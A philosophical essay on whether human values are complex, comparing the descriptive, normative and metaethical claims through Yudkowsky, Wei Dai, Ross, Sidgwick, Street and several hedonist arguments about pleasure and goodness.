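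A deeper form of the objection is that the octopus's pain is bad because of what it is like for the octopus, and that human psychology has nothing to do with it. Yudkowsky can agree, since on his view the pain is bad because it hurts, just as saving the child is right because the child lives. The objection is harder for Lewis, who reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. But neither of them can say that octopuses who were indifferent to human pain would be making a mistake. The octopuses' nearest word to "bad" would refer to a different function, and they could apply it correctly while watching people suffer. Yudkowsky accepts that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind, and that none would move a machine that wanted only paperclips. A realist can accept this too and still say that the indifferent octopuses are wrong, just as arithmetic is true even if some creature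 cannot follow a proof.

Robin Hanson, the economist who started *Overcoming Bias*, raised a different doubt in response to *Value is Fragile*. He asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, if nearly all other values would lead to a worthless future. A theory that implies our values arose by such luck deserves some suspicion. Hanson returned to the subject in a 2025 criticism of arguments about AI.

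Yudkowsky answered that human evolution only looks lucky because people judge it by the values it gave them. If ten species evolved on ten planets and each ranked its own values above those of the other nine, all ten would think themselves fortunate, and there would be no miracle to explain. This reply deals with the suspicion about luck by conceding that human values are special only by human standards, which is a large part of what Hanson suspected.

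The concession does not require anyone to care less about human values, since a person can love her own children most without believing that they are the best children in the world. But it raises the question of how different other species' values would be. Yudkowsky thought it very likely that evolved aliens would have something like pleasure and pain, less likely that they would get bored as we do, and unlikely that they would have a sense of humour. A galaxy full of such creatures would contain a good deal of pleasure, so by human standards it would be much better than a galaxy full of paperclips.

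## Which of the three claims follow from which

None of the three claims entails either of the others on its own. The metaethical claim ties what is good to human attitudes, but the normative claim follows from it and the descriptive claim only with a further premise about what people would want after reflection. Wei Dai has argued that nobody has good grounds for that premise.

### Four counterexamples

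Six entailments between single claims are possible, and four cases rule them all out.

Ross held that virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice are good regardless of what anyone wants. His theory is consistent with Butler's view that people want many things for their own sake. Someone can therefore accept both the descriptive and normative claims but reject the metaethical claim, so neither entails it.

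Suppose that psychological hedonism were true of everyone and that people's wants made things valuable. Pleasure would be the only good. The metaethical claim would be true and the other two false, so it entails neither of them. Moore thought that Mill had argued in roughly this way. Mill wrote that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it, and he held that people desire nothing but happiness and its parts. Moore accused him of confusing "desirable" with "desired". Many readers of Mill think the accusation unfair, since a desire can be evidence that its object is good without making it good. But the view that Moore attributed to Mill is consistent, so it works as a counterexample whether or not Mill held it.

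Sidgwick's view shows that the descriptive claim does not entail the normative one. He thought that people often want things other than pleasure, but that only pleasure is good for its own sake. Defining "good" as "what human beings value" could rule out his view, but *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a LessWrong essay, objects that nobody gets to choose the definition of a common word. The definition would also make Sidgwick's view contradictory, yet people who disagree with him usually find it intelligible.

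The normative claim does not entail the descriptive one. If everyone in a village took a drug that made them want only paperclips, the descriptive claim would be false of them. But if Ross is right, knowledge and kindness would still be as good there as anywhere else.

A hedonist can reject the metaethical claim as firmly as Ross did, by saying that enjoyment would be good even if everybody stopped caring about it. Hedonists think that a concert is valuable because people enjoy it, and enjoyment is a psychological fact, but the metaethical claim is also about why enjoyment itself is good.

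### The eight combinations

Each claim can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and the Greek philosopher Epicurus held one of them. On the usual reading, he thought that people ultimately pursue only pleasure and that pleasure is good by nature. He pointed out that newborn animals seek pleasure before anyone has taught them anything, and took this as evidence that pleasure is good, not as what makes it good.

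| Descriptive: people want many things | Normative: many things are good | Metaethical: psychology makes them good | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky, on the usual reading |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ross, Moore |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nobody prominent, but Dai defends its possibility |
| Yes | No | No | Sidgwick |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nobody prominent |
| No | Yes | No | Nobody prominent |
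| No | No | Yes | Mill, as Moore read him |
| No | No | No | Epicurus |

It is consistent to hold that people want only one thing although many things are good, whether or not psychology makes things good. If it doesn't, a pessimist might believe that human beings care only about their own pleasure and that this blinds them to everything else worth having. If it does, Lewis's theory allows the same result. If the attitudes of people as they actually are fix what is valuable, many things would still be good even if everyone took the drug and came to want only one. But nobody seems to defend either combination as a view of real people. Someone who believed that people want only pleasure would lose much of the ordinary evidence that anything else is good, such as the parent who refuses the forgetting pill.

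The views of Epicurus and of Mill, as Moore read him, had defenders, but both depend on psychological hedonism, which is probably false. That leaves the four combinations that accept the descriptive claim. Ross, Sidgwick, Yudkowsky and Dai could agree about the results of every experiment on human motives and still disagree about what is good and why.

Yudkowsky's place in the table is uncertain. If he uses "right" to refer to a fixed function, he agrees with Ross that kindness would be good even if nobody valued it, so he belongs in Ross's row.

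### An inference that works

Three premises together do support the normative claim:

1. People want many different things for their own sake.
2. A thing is good for its own sake if people would want it for its own sake after full reflection, and their wanting it is what makes it good.
3. Reflection would leave people with many of these wants, still separate from one another.

It follows that many things are good for their own sake and that none of them reduces to another. Suppose a woman wants company, knowledge, status and her children's safety. She thinks about why she wants status, concludes that she only feared her neighbours' contempt, and stops wanting it. The other three wants survive, and she can't find one want that explains them all. On the second premise, company, knowledge and her children's safety are three separate goods. If other people's reflection went differently, one would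 have to say whose attitudes count, but the argument would have the same form whatever the answer.

The inference fails if any premise is missing. Without the premise that people want many things, reflection may start with only one want, as in the drugged village. There might still be many goods, because reflection can also create wants, as when a child who has never heard music comes to love it, but that would not follow from the premise that reflection preserves wants.

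Without the premise that attitudes make things good, the conclusion can be false even if everyone's wants survive reflection. Sidgwick could accept that people would still want friendship for its own sake after any amount of thought. He could explain that people get more pleasure from friendship when they care about their friends, and not just about the pleasure of having them. The want would then be worth keeping, but pleasure would still be the only good. A pluralist who shares Sidgwick's realism can treat the surviving want as fallible evidence that friendship is good in itself.

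Without the premise about what reflection preserves, a person may start with a thousand wants and have only one left after reflection. The wants that survive must also remain distinct. If the woman realised that she valued company and knowledge only as kinds of contact with reality, she would have one good rather than two.

A simple subjectivist, who judges what is good by people's present wants, doesn't need the premise about reflection, and for her the descriptive and normative claims are either both true or both false. But she has to count revenge as good if people want it for its own sake, which is why most subjectivists appeal to reflection. For them, the inference from how many things people want to how many goods there are depends entirely on the premise about reflection.

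### Dai's objection

In an earlier post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai accepted that people have many values that do not reduce to one another, and argued only that complex values may lead to a simple future. In his example, an alien has all the values of a typical human and also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. This desire is far stronger than the alien's other values. The alien behaves much like a human while it can't satisfy this desire, but if it could shape the universe, the result would be monotonous.

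In his 2011 post, Dai went further and questioned whether people have many values in the sense that matters. He was responding to posts by the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, which suggested that a person's actual values are the ones he would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Dai agreed that people's apparent values are complex, but he thought most of them could easily be "mere behavior" that people would discard after enough reflection. Yudkowsky's evolutionary story explains why human beings have so many separate drives, but it gives no reason to think they would endorse those drives.

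*Tendencies in Reflective Equilibrium*, a post about how people reconcile their judgements, gives an example of what they might discard. A man called Bob decides how long thieves should spend in prison. He seems to imagine the crime, notice how unpleasant it feels, and propose a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. The sentence may be longer if the thief is homeless, because images of crime may come to mind more easily, or if Bob is hungry. An exact description of how Bob sentences people would therefore have to include his hunger. If he noticed this, he would surely not want his hunger to count, and he might replace his feelings with a formula based on the amount stolen.

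Dai applied the same treatment to boredom, which Yudkowsky considers an essential value. When he asked himself why he wouldn't want a future in which people never got bored and could enjoy the same thing over and over, he found an aversion to things that look too easy. The only reason he could think of for this aversion was that he wanted to show others that he liked a challenge, and he did not want to base his preferences about the future on that. He said that the longer he thought about his sympathy for other people and his wish not to have an outside agent control his life too closely, the less clear it became why he should keep them.

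He also shifted the burden of proof. On his view, people reflect by starting with their emotions, habits and intuitions and deciding which to make into preferences, rather than starting with a set of preferences and deciding which to discard. They therefore need a reason to include boredom, and can leave it out if they find none.

This demand is too strong, because pleasure would fail it too. A person who asks why he should turn his liking for pleasure into a preference about the future may find no answer except that he likes it. If that kind of answer is acceptable for pleasure, it is also acceptable for novelty or the company of friends. If it isn't, reflection leaves no values at all, which is simpler than hedonism. Dai needs some reason to treat the one value he keeps differently from those he drops.

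Dai's explanation of his dislike of easy things is also less damaging than it looks. A woman may learn that she first took up mathematics to impress her father and still love it for its own sake. The explanation would undermine her love if she wanted mathematics only as a means to his approval, and she can test this by asking whether she would continue after his death. Dai's dislike of easy things did not survive his own scrutiny, but other people's might survive theirs.

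Dai pointed out that the evolutionary argument, if sound, would apply to everybody, so anyone who believed his own values were simple would be objectively wrong. If considered values depend on reflection, the argument doesn't establish this. Dai could make this objection without proving that anyone's considered values are simple. He rightly suggested that defenders of complexity may have to fall back on saying that people with simple values have plans that are bad by other people's standards.

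### Messy brains and simple values

One commenter on the 2011 post answered that simple values are improbable from the start, because only a few of the many possible sets of values are simple. To have simple values, humans would need cleanly built minds with an explicit goal in charge, but human brains have accidental complications everywhere. The commenter compared expecting all that information to reduce to a short summary with expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner with its molecules on a regular grid. The commenter saw no more reason to favour simple values than to favour the idea that the future should contain an exact copy of oneself from 1995.

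This is close to the counting argument for strings, which proves that fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹ strings can be compressed by *k* bits. If someone picked a person's values at random from all the strings of a million bits, the chance that a thousand-bit program could print them would be below 1 in 2⁹⁹⁸ ⁹⁹⁹, which is too low for anyone to take the hypothesis seriously.

But considered values are not picked at random. People form them by reflecting on what is already in their brains, and a process can turn a complicated input into a simple output. For example, the record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, but the share of heads, rounded to one decimal place, will almost certainly be 0.5. The counting argument applies to the record but not to the rounded share.

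If a program *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), then K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + *c*, where *c* depends only on *f*. The output can't be much more complex than the input, but it can be far simpler. So if a program could carry out a person's reflection using nothing from outside the brain, the complexity of the brain sets an upper limit, but no lower limit, on how complex that person's considered values can be.

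The comparison with air has the same weakness. Air molecules spread out because nothing arranges them, but water molecules line up on a regular grid when water freezes, even though a grid is only one of an enormous number of possible arrangements. Whether considered values are simple depends on whether reflection arranges them as freezing arranges water molecules.

In reply, Dai made the related point that much of the brain's complexity is plainly irrelevant to what a person values, such as the random cursing of someone with Tourette syndrome or exactly how easily some people become addicted to gambling. He said a further argument is needed to show that a substantial part of the rest is relevant, especially for people who would discard it. Another commenter asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare, since large parts of mathematics consist of simple things. Minds may well differ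 from those parts of mathematics, but that claim needs an argument.

The commenter's reply has some force. If we know nothing about what reflection does, it is reasonable to expect the result to keep much of the character of what went in. Removing the influence of Bob's lunch, for example, would change little. But philosophers' reflection has sometimes led to much larger changes. Ross, who trusted his ordinary convictions more than most philosophers did, reduced the list of goods to four, and Sidgwick reduced it to one. Philosophers have an unusual taste for theory, so their example does not show what most people would do, but it does show that an intelligent person can begin with ordinary wants and arrive at monism without having a strange brain.

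### Values that protect themselves

Another commenter suggested that many values, such as the desire for varied experiences and the desire to protect the people one loves, would survive because having them gives a person reason to keep them. If a mother is offered a way to stop loving her son, she will consider what would happen to him if she accepted, and her love gives her a reason to refuse. By contrast, a smoker may welcome a cure for his craving, since he wants to be healthy and the craving gives him little reason to worry about a future without it.

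Someone correctly replied that many beliefs also lead people to dismiss the evidence against them, and that this is little reason to hold those beliefs. For example, a man who falsely believes that every newspaper is part of a conspiracy will dismiss the newspapers that deny it.

How well the comparison works depends on the metaethical claim. The conspiracy theorist is wrong because his belief doesn't match the facts about newspapers. If there are similar facts about value, as Ross thought, a value that survives only because it rejects every challenge may be mistaken in the same way. But if surviving reflection is what makes a thing valuable, there is no separate fact that the mother's love could fail to match. A subjectivist may still call her reflection incomplete if she refused to listen to arguments, but not if she listened to all of them and went on loving her son. So the reply that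 values defend themselves is good for a subjectivist but weak for a realist.

It does not help every value equally. Boredom is a doubtful case, since Dai sometimes wished that he got bored less easily, and a person can dislike being bored and still want a varied future. Someone who believes that a good morality must be simple can also defend that belief by appealing to it. He will count each further value as a defect, and will treat the loss of simplicity as a reason against any argument for variety.

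A later comment suggested that reflection mostly ranks values and seldom deletes them. The commenter wanted to write a novel and also liked to read funny websites, which was a fault only when it got in the way of the novel. If this is typical, reflection could change people's priorities a great deal without reducing the number of things they value. Ross, for example, ranked pleasure below virtue and knowledge but kept it on his list. But the suggestion assumes that the commenter limited the websites because they conflicted with something better. Bob had no such reason for ignoring his lunch. He would think that it had nothing to do with justice, and a hedonist may come to dismiss values other than pleasure in the same way.

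### Where reflection starts

Several commenters doubted that reflection has a single, definite result. One pointed out that if reflective equilibrium is where a person would end up after changing his own mind without limit, it depends heavily on where he starts. The commenter would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, Dai would begin by weakening his own, and a stupid person would end up somewhere stupid. The commenter concluded that this idea of reflective equilibrium is almost useless.

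Dai agreed about the divergence and thought ordinary thinking would also produce it, without any changes to the brain, because people start with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between their intuitions. He added that the idea was still useful for showing that nobody has an argument that people's actual values are complex.

If the result of reflection depends on the starting point, nobody can infer from the variety of human wants that everyone has many considered values. Dai can't infer that they have few either, and he did not claim to. The premise that reflection leaves many wants may be true of one person and false of another. Street could accept this, since on her view things are always good from someone's standpoint. It is a harder problem for someone who wants a single answer for all human beings, because even a slight initial taste for simplicity could make a large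 difference to the result.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic worry about this kind of reflection. If the truth about value is whatever a person's inquiry would end with, it is hard to say what she is trying to find out. He compares such an inquiry to map-making with no territory. A person who asks whether she should keep her love of novelty can't answer by predicting that she will keep it, so she has to decide on some other ground.

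One commenter proposed making the equilibrium as close as possible to the values he already had. Since those were complex, the result probably would be too. This is a reasonable policy for someone who likes his present values, but it gives someone who distrusts them no reason to reject a less cautious policy.

### Whether a subjectivist has reason to simplify

Another of Dai's critics predicted that the wish for simple values would disappear with a better understanding of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. This critic wrote that the usual arguments for the principle apply to facts and not to values. Michael Zhao develops a similar thought in detail in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, where he asks why moral philosophers should ever prefer a simple theory that conflicts with their judgements to a complicated one that fits them.

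For people who believe in moral truths, he answers that a simple theory may be more likely to be true. Suppose ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, all seem wrong. If the moral status of each kind is independent of the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong. If one feature, such as causing suffering, determines the status of all ten, and there are four candidates for that feature, there are only four possible patterns. If the patterns within each theory are equally likely, the one we observe had a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the first theory and 1 in 4 on the second. Observing it should therefore raise the odds of the second theory relative to the first by a factor of 256.

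Zhao's example is about duties. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* separates this kind of pluralism from pluralism about goods, but the same reasoning applies to both. The weak point in the reasoning is the assumption of equal chances. Ross thought it self-evident that one has a duty to keep promises, so the observed pattern was unsurprising on his theory. Zhao allows for this, saying that realists should simplify if they expected the moral truth to be simple or have little confidence in their ordinary judgements. Ross was very confident in his and ended up with a complicated theory, while Michael Huemer, another intuitionist, thinks that many ordinary judgements are unreliable and favours revising them.

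Zhao doubts that people who deny moral truths have any good reason to prefer a simple moral theory. Ease of use does not seem to be one, because most people make everyday moral judgements without effort, while someone who applied hedonistic utilitarianism directly would have to calculate the consequences of many possible acts. They might instead appeal to Shelly Kagan's rule against "dangling distinctions", which rejects any moral distinction that no more general one explains. Kagan's example is a slaveholder who finds that skin colour accounts for his intuitions about whom he must help. Zhao objects that most people reject the slaveholder's distinction but, after reflection, still accept others that nothing deeper explains, such as the distinction between harming someone and letting harm happen. The same objection applies to Dai's similar demand that each value have a reason.

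Zhao defines realism broadly enough to include theories on which moral truths depend on minds. A subjectivist who thinks that considered attitudes make things good therefore counts as a realist in his sense, and she could use his argument for simplicity. But on her view moral truths are facts about human attitudes, which are products of natural selection and upbringing, so she has much less reason to expect them to be simple than a physicist has to expect simple laws.

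This explains why the three claims often go together although none entails another. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a comment on Dai's earlier post that if value depends on what human beings are like, it can get its complexity from them without violating Occam's razor, whereas moral realism fits well with simple value. Ross's example shows that a realist can accept complex value too. Ord also warned LessWrong's readers against treating anti-realism as nearly certain. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism, though among specialists in metaethics the figures were closer, at 42.5% and 38.2%.

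For the subjectivist, a taste for simplicity is one attitude among others and has no special authority. Most people would probably give up this taste rather than their friends. But someone who cared enough about simplicity might, after reflection, value only one thing, and subjectivism does not imply that he has made a mistake.

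## How a hedonistic utilitarian can accept many motives and one good

Hedonistic utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone. This view includes no claim about what people want, so a hedonistic utilitarian can agree with Yudkowsky that people want many things for their own sake. Unless wanting a thing makes it good, they can also consistently hold, as Sidgwick did, that each of these things is good only so far as it brings somebody pleasure or spares somebody pain.

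A hedonistic utilitarian even has reason to hope that people want things other than pleasure. Sidgwick called it the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism" that the desire for pleasure defeats itself when it is too strong. Scholars, for example, enjoy their work most when curiosity takes their minds off themselves. Or suppose a man visits a sick friend. If he goes because he cares about his friend, the visit gives the two of them 10 units of pleasure. If he goes only to produce pleasure, the friend notices and the visit gives them 4. By the hedonist's own standard, then, it is better that the man cares about his friend for the friend's sake. Tännsjö's *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998) accordingly treats the doctrine as a criterion of which acts are right, not as a method people should use for every decision.

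Consistency doesn't make the position plausible, though. Someone could just as consistently hold that people want many things and that only salt is good. Most of the things on Frankena's list are something other than pleasure or happiness, and a hedonist has to say that people who value those other things for their own sake are mistaken. If human wants and convictions are evidence of what is good, it would be odd for them to be right about pleasure and wrong about nearly everything else.

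The hedonist therefore needs a debunking argument, one that traces a belief to a cause unconnected with its truth. As Kahane (2014) stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality*, such an argument doesn't prove the belief false. If a man learns that he trusts a bridge only because a hypnotist told him to, he has lost his reason for trusting it, but the bridge may still be safe. The hedonist's difficulty is finding an argument that undermines people's belief in the other goods but not their belief that pleasure is good.

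### How happiness shapes desires

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, tries to explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. His subject is well-being, and by "happiness" he means a class of mental states. He thinks that critics of hedonism overlook the difference between what people want and what benefits them because the word "matters" covers both. A woman who says it matters to her whether it rains means that she wants one kind of weather, not that her well-being partly consists in the weather.

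He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a powerfully addictive chemical to cigarettes. Nearly everyone wants only to smoke, and wants it for its own sake. Smoking gives them no pleasure, and they refuse a cure when offered one. If a nearly universal final desire were conclusive evidence of what is good for people, smoking would be the only thing good for these people, which is hard to believe. So what people want is at best fallible evidence of what is good for them.

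Fallible evidence still counts for something, so Silverstein also explains how the desire for contact with reality arises. He takes the psychology from the American philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton:

1. Happiness strengthens the desires that led to it, and unhappiness weakens the desires that led to it.
2. A desire that has often led to happiness comes to aim at its object for the object's own sake.
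3. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people come to want contact with reality for its own sake.
4. People would therefore refuse the machine even if happiness were the only thing good for them.
5. So their refusal is little evidence against hedonism.

A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, come to love it for its own sake, and keep studying through a year when it makes her miserable. Silverstein expects her desire to fade eventually if the misery continues, but until then she wants something that no longer gives her pleasure.

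The argument would greatly weaken the experience machine objection to hedonism. Suppose there is a 95% chance that most people would refuse the machine if contact with reality is good in itself, and a 90% chance if only happiness is good. Someone who initially thinks hedonism ten times as probable as pluralism should still think it about nine and a half times as probable after learning that most people refuse.

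Silverstein also draws the stronger conclusion that happiness is the only thing good in itself for a person. He argues that all our desires trace back to happiness, which would otherwise be a mysterious coincidence. But natural selection offers another explanation. According to Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, it attached rewards to whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Our desires therefore trace back to reproduction at least as surely as they do to happiness, and so does our capacity for happiness. Nobody concludes from this that leaving descendants is the only good, so tracing our desires to happiness doesn't show that happiness is the only good either.

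Silverstein can give up the bolder conclusion and keep the explanation of the refusal. As he says, the explanation doesn't require happiness to be the source of every desire. But it does require happiness to have produced the desire behind the refusal, and that desire could have another source, such as an inborn curiosity about the world.

Silverstein also suggests that people may reject life on the machine because it is ugly, or because it develops none of the capacities central to human nature, and that such a life could still be good for the person who lives it. This reply protects hedonism about well-being, but a hedonistic utilitarian cannot use it. If ugliness or undeveloped capacities in themselves make a life worse in any way, pleasure is not the only final good. The hedonistic utilitarian has to say that people are mistaken in seeing these other kinds of value, which leaves him with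 more convictions to explain.

### Evolution and the badness of pain

Natural selection might discredit a much wider range of convictions than the desire for reality. In 2006 Sharon Street posed this problem as a dilemma for realists, who think facts about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Her premise is that selection has strongly influenced what people value. If selection had no connection with the independent facts, our judgements could match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists may answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the facts, but this is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one explains as much. Parents who valued their children's lives looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not those lives had any independent value. Street concludes that realism is false.

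The utilitarians de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accept much of this and use it for their own purposes. Sidgwick had ended his main work in despair, because egoism and universal benevolence seemed to him equally rational. Universal benevolence is the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue, in outline:

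1. A conviction about what people ought to do is unreliable if a process that doesn't track the truth explains why people hold it.
2. Natural selection explains why people give special weight to themselves and their families, and it doesn't track moral truth.
3. Selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence, which people reach by reasoning.
4. So universal benevolence survives, and its rivals lose their support.

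Reasoning evolved too, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it helped our ancestors by letting them discover truths about the world. They think it also lets us discover some moral truths.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that the evolutionary argument can defeat egoism without also defeating benevolence. Selection should favour people who care about themselves and their relatives. Pure egoists care no more about their relatives than about strangers, so egoism is about as far from what selection favours as benevolence is. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have replied that they remain unconvinced. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that the evolutionary argument defeats both principles or neither.

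Crisp now leans towards impartiality for a different reason. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants will give up their own good for others without caring whose good it is. The first group seems to him less rational. This argument is better than the one from evolution because it doesn't depend on guesses about prehistoric life.

Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, their argument supports only the utilitarian half of hedonistic utilitarianism. Universal benevolence requires people to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. Two people could accept it while one counts only pleasure as good and the other counts pleasure and knowledge. Kahane notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves call the principle "empty of content" without a theory of well-being.

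If a hedonist extends the argument to goods, it ought to discredit the conviction that pain is bad too. Selection explains why people value friends, status and knowledge, so perhaps those convictions are unreliable, but it explains the one about pain even more easily. Street asks her readers to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking and sought it out. Such a creature would leave few descendants.

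Kahane turns this into a dilemma. If the evolutionary argument against partiality succeeds, a parallel argument removes our reason to believe that suffering is bad. Under universal benevolence, we would then have to promote everyone's good equally without any idea what to promote. But if we can defend the belief about suffering, Kahane thinks the argument against partiality fails. He advises utilitarians not to use evolutionary debunking at all.

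De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated part of the problem, replying that if evolution explains away every theory of well-being, no theory gains an advantage over the others, and one of them may still be true. Kahane compares this to followers of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that someone brainwashed them all. They can't simply resume their disagreement, because none of them has any reason left to think the leader great. Kahane is right, so the hedonist needs support for the belief about pain that doesn't depend on the discredited process and doesn't also support the partial beliefs.

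### Looking inward

The obvious candidate is the experience of pain itself. Rachels, in *Hedonic Value*, a dissertation of 1998, argued that severe pain gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, builds a complete case for hedonism on this idea, and starts from moral disagreement instead of evolution. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

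1. When people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about such questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs that come from reliable processes.
4. Moral intuition, emotion and the search for reflective equilibrium are not reliable processes in ethics.
5. Introspection, the process of attending to what one's own experience is like, is reliable, and it shows that pleasure is good.
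6. So we should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever it implies, and give up all our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu's example of disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus and his son Telemachus hang twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the men who had courted Odysseus's wife. The poem treats the killings as a small episode in a happy ending. If intuition led the Greeks to accept this, and led others to accept slavery and the burning of widows, we should not trust it merely because the intuitions are ours. Reflective equilibrium doesn't help, because it tests moral beliefs against other moral beliefs that come from the same source.

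On this view, introspection is different because it works well on other subjects. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. When she eats something delicious, she can notice in the same way that her experience is good. Anyone else who had the same experience would also be having a good one, so the argument supports concern for everyone's pleasure. Sinhababu attributes the belief that sexual pleasure is bad to guilt and disgust, which he considers unreliable.

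This is also a reply to Street and Kahane. Animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have misjudged their surroundings and died, so selection would have favored accurate introspection. The belief that pleasure is good would then be a by-product of a capacity that evolved to be accurate, whereas special concern for one's own children would not. If Sinhababu is right about what introspection shows, he avoids both horns of Kahane's dilemma.

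The argument is weakest in its claim that introspection shows pleasure to be good. A pleasant experience feels good, but the hedonist needs it to be good in the sense that gives people a reason to bring it about. The brightness of an experience of yellow, for example, gives nobody a reason to look at lemons. Carlsmith (2022) makes this objection to two versions of the argument in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. If the value of pleasure is something separate from the pleasure, it is unclear how feeling the pleasure acquaints anyone with the value. If the value is a natural property such as pleasantness, being acquainted with pleasantness doesn't show that the two are the same, just as a child can know what water is like without knowing that it is H₂O.

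Sinhababu accepts the comparison with water and adds a theory of moral feelings to fill the gap. On this theory, a state of affairs is good if hope and delight accurately represent it, and these feelings represent things by sharing their pleasant character. Pleasure has that character, so hope and delight represent it accurately, and it is good. But he leaves the defence of his claim about how feelings represent things for another occasion, and a pluralist has good reason to deny it. A mathematician delighted that somebody has proved a theorem would say that her delight is about the proof. On Sinhababu's theory, her delight is accurate only if the proof increases pleasure or reduces pain, which is close to assuming hedonism.

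Sinhababu's conclusion is also weaker than ordinary hedonism, because he says that we should doubt, not deny, that other things are good. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, a later and shorter version, claims that pleasure is probably the only good thing. The unreliability of our other moral beliefs doesn't support this claim, because it gives us no reason to think that other things aren't good.

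The difference can affect what people should do. If we have no more reason to think knowledge good in itself than to think it bad in itself, the two possibilities cancel out, and we should consider only pleasure. But someone who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a discovery is in itself worth 100 units of pleasure, and no chance that it is bad, should treat it as worth 5 units. She would act like a pluralist who gives knowledge a small value.

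### Pleasure and the meaning of "good"

Analytic hedonism would close the gap between feeling good and being good by definition. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, defends it with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Pleasant experiences share a felt quality that nobody can describe accurately without calling it good or positive.
2. This quality gives our concept of intrinsic goodness its content.
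3. So to be intrinsically good is to have this quality.
4. Only experiences can have a felt quality.
5. So only pleasant experiences are intrinsically good.

Rawlette supports the claim about description by imagining a scientist making an inventory of human experience. He has listed the colours, sounds and smells, and two qualities remain that he can describe only as "good" and "bad". She supports the claim about the concept by arguing that beings who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue and avoid things, but would not know what it is for a pursuit to be justified.

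Moore's best-known objection to definitions of this kind is that "Is pleasure good?" seems an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette answers that the question seems open only because "good" has several senses. A heavy drinker's pleasure may be bad for his liver, and a torturer's pleasure is a sign of terrible character. If we ask only whether pleasure is *intrinsically* good, she thinks the question is no longer open. Someone who sincerely said that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way would seem to be talking about some other feeling.

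At best, this reply shows that pleasure is good in itself, which Ross also believed, other things being equal. Hedonism adds that nothing else is. If Rawlette's definition were correct, the sentence "Knowledge is good in itself, although it is not a feeling" would contradict itself, as "He is a married bachelor" does. Yet Ross defended that claim at length, and readers who disagree with him have no trouble understanding it. Rawlette could reply that people often miss contradictions. Many students deny that 0.999… equals 1, although it follows from what the symbols mean. But her own case for the definition relies on which sentences sound incoherent, so she can't easily dismiss the ones that sound fine.

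The origin of a concept also doesn't determine what it applies to. A child may learn the word "heavy" by lifting things and later apply it correctly to planets. Similarly, we may acquire the idea of goodness from pleasure and then find that it applies to kindness as well. A narrower difficulty is that Rawlette defines intrinsic goodness as value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. A pluralist could accept that definition and still say that friendship and contact with reality are good for their own sake because of their relations to other things.

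Rawlette also has to answer philosophers who think that pain is bad only because of our attitude towards it. Street holds that pain is a sensation that a creature takes, without reflection, as a reason to make it stop. Christine Korsgaard points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser makes pain less horrible, although on her account the sensations stay the same. Rawlette replies that pain has two parts, a sensation and a feeling of badness. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still feel the sensation but no longer mind it, and she argues that they have lost the feeling of badness. This feeling can't be a plan to avoid the sensation, because newborn babies suffer but make no plans.

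Rawlette also cites the experience of Paul Brand, a doctor who worked with leprosy patients. The disease had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet, so they injured themselves without noticing. Brand gave them gloves and socks with pressure sensors that signalled danger, but the patients ignored the signals. When he made the system cause pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, they turned it off. Rawlette infers that people heed a warning only if it feels bad. The story shows that pain moves people in a way that a neutral signal does not, but Street could explain it equally well by saying that the patients took the pain, but not the signal, as a reason to act. If Street is right, pain is bad because of an attitude, and the metaethical claim is true at least of pain.

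### Two positions on the metaethical claim

A hedonist can deny that human psychology makes things valuable, as Sidgwick, Sinhababu, Rawlette and Tännsjö all do in their own ways. The main attraction of this position is that it lets the hedonist say that a person who still values knowledge for its own sake after long reflection is mistaken. But the hedonist then has to explain how anyone knows that pleasure is good, and that nothing else is, in spite of Street's dilemma.

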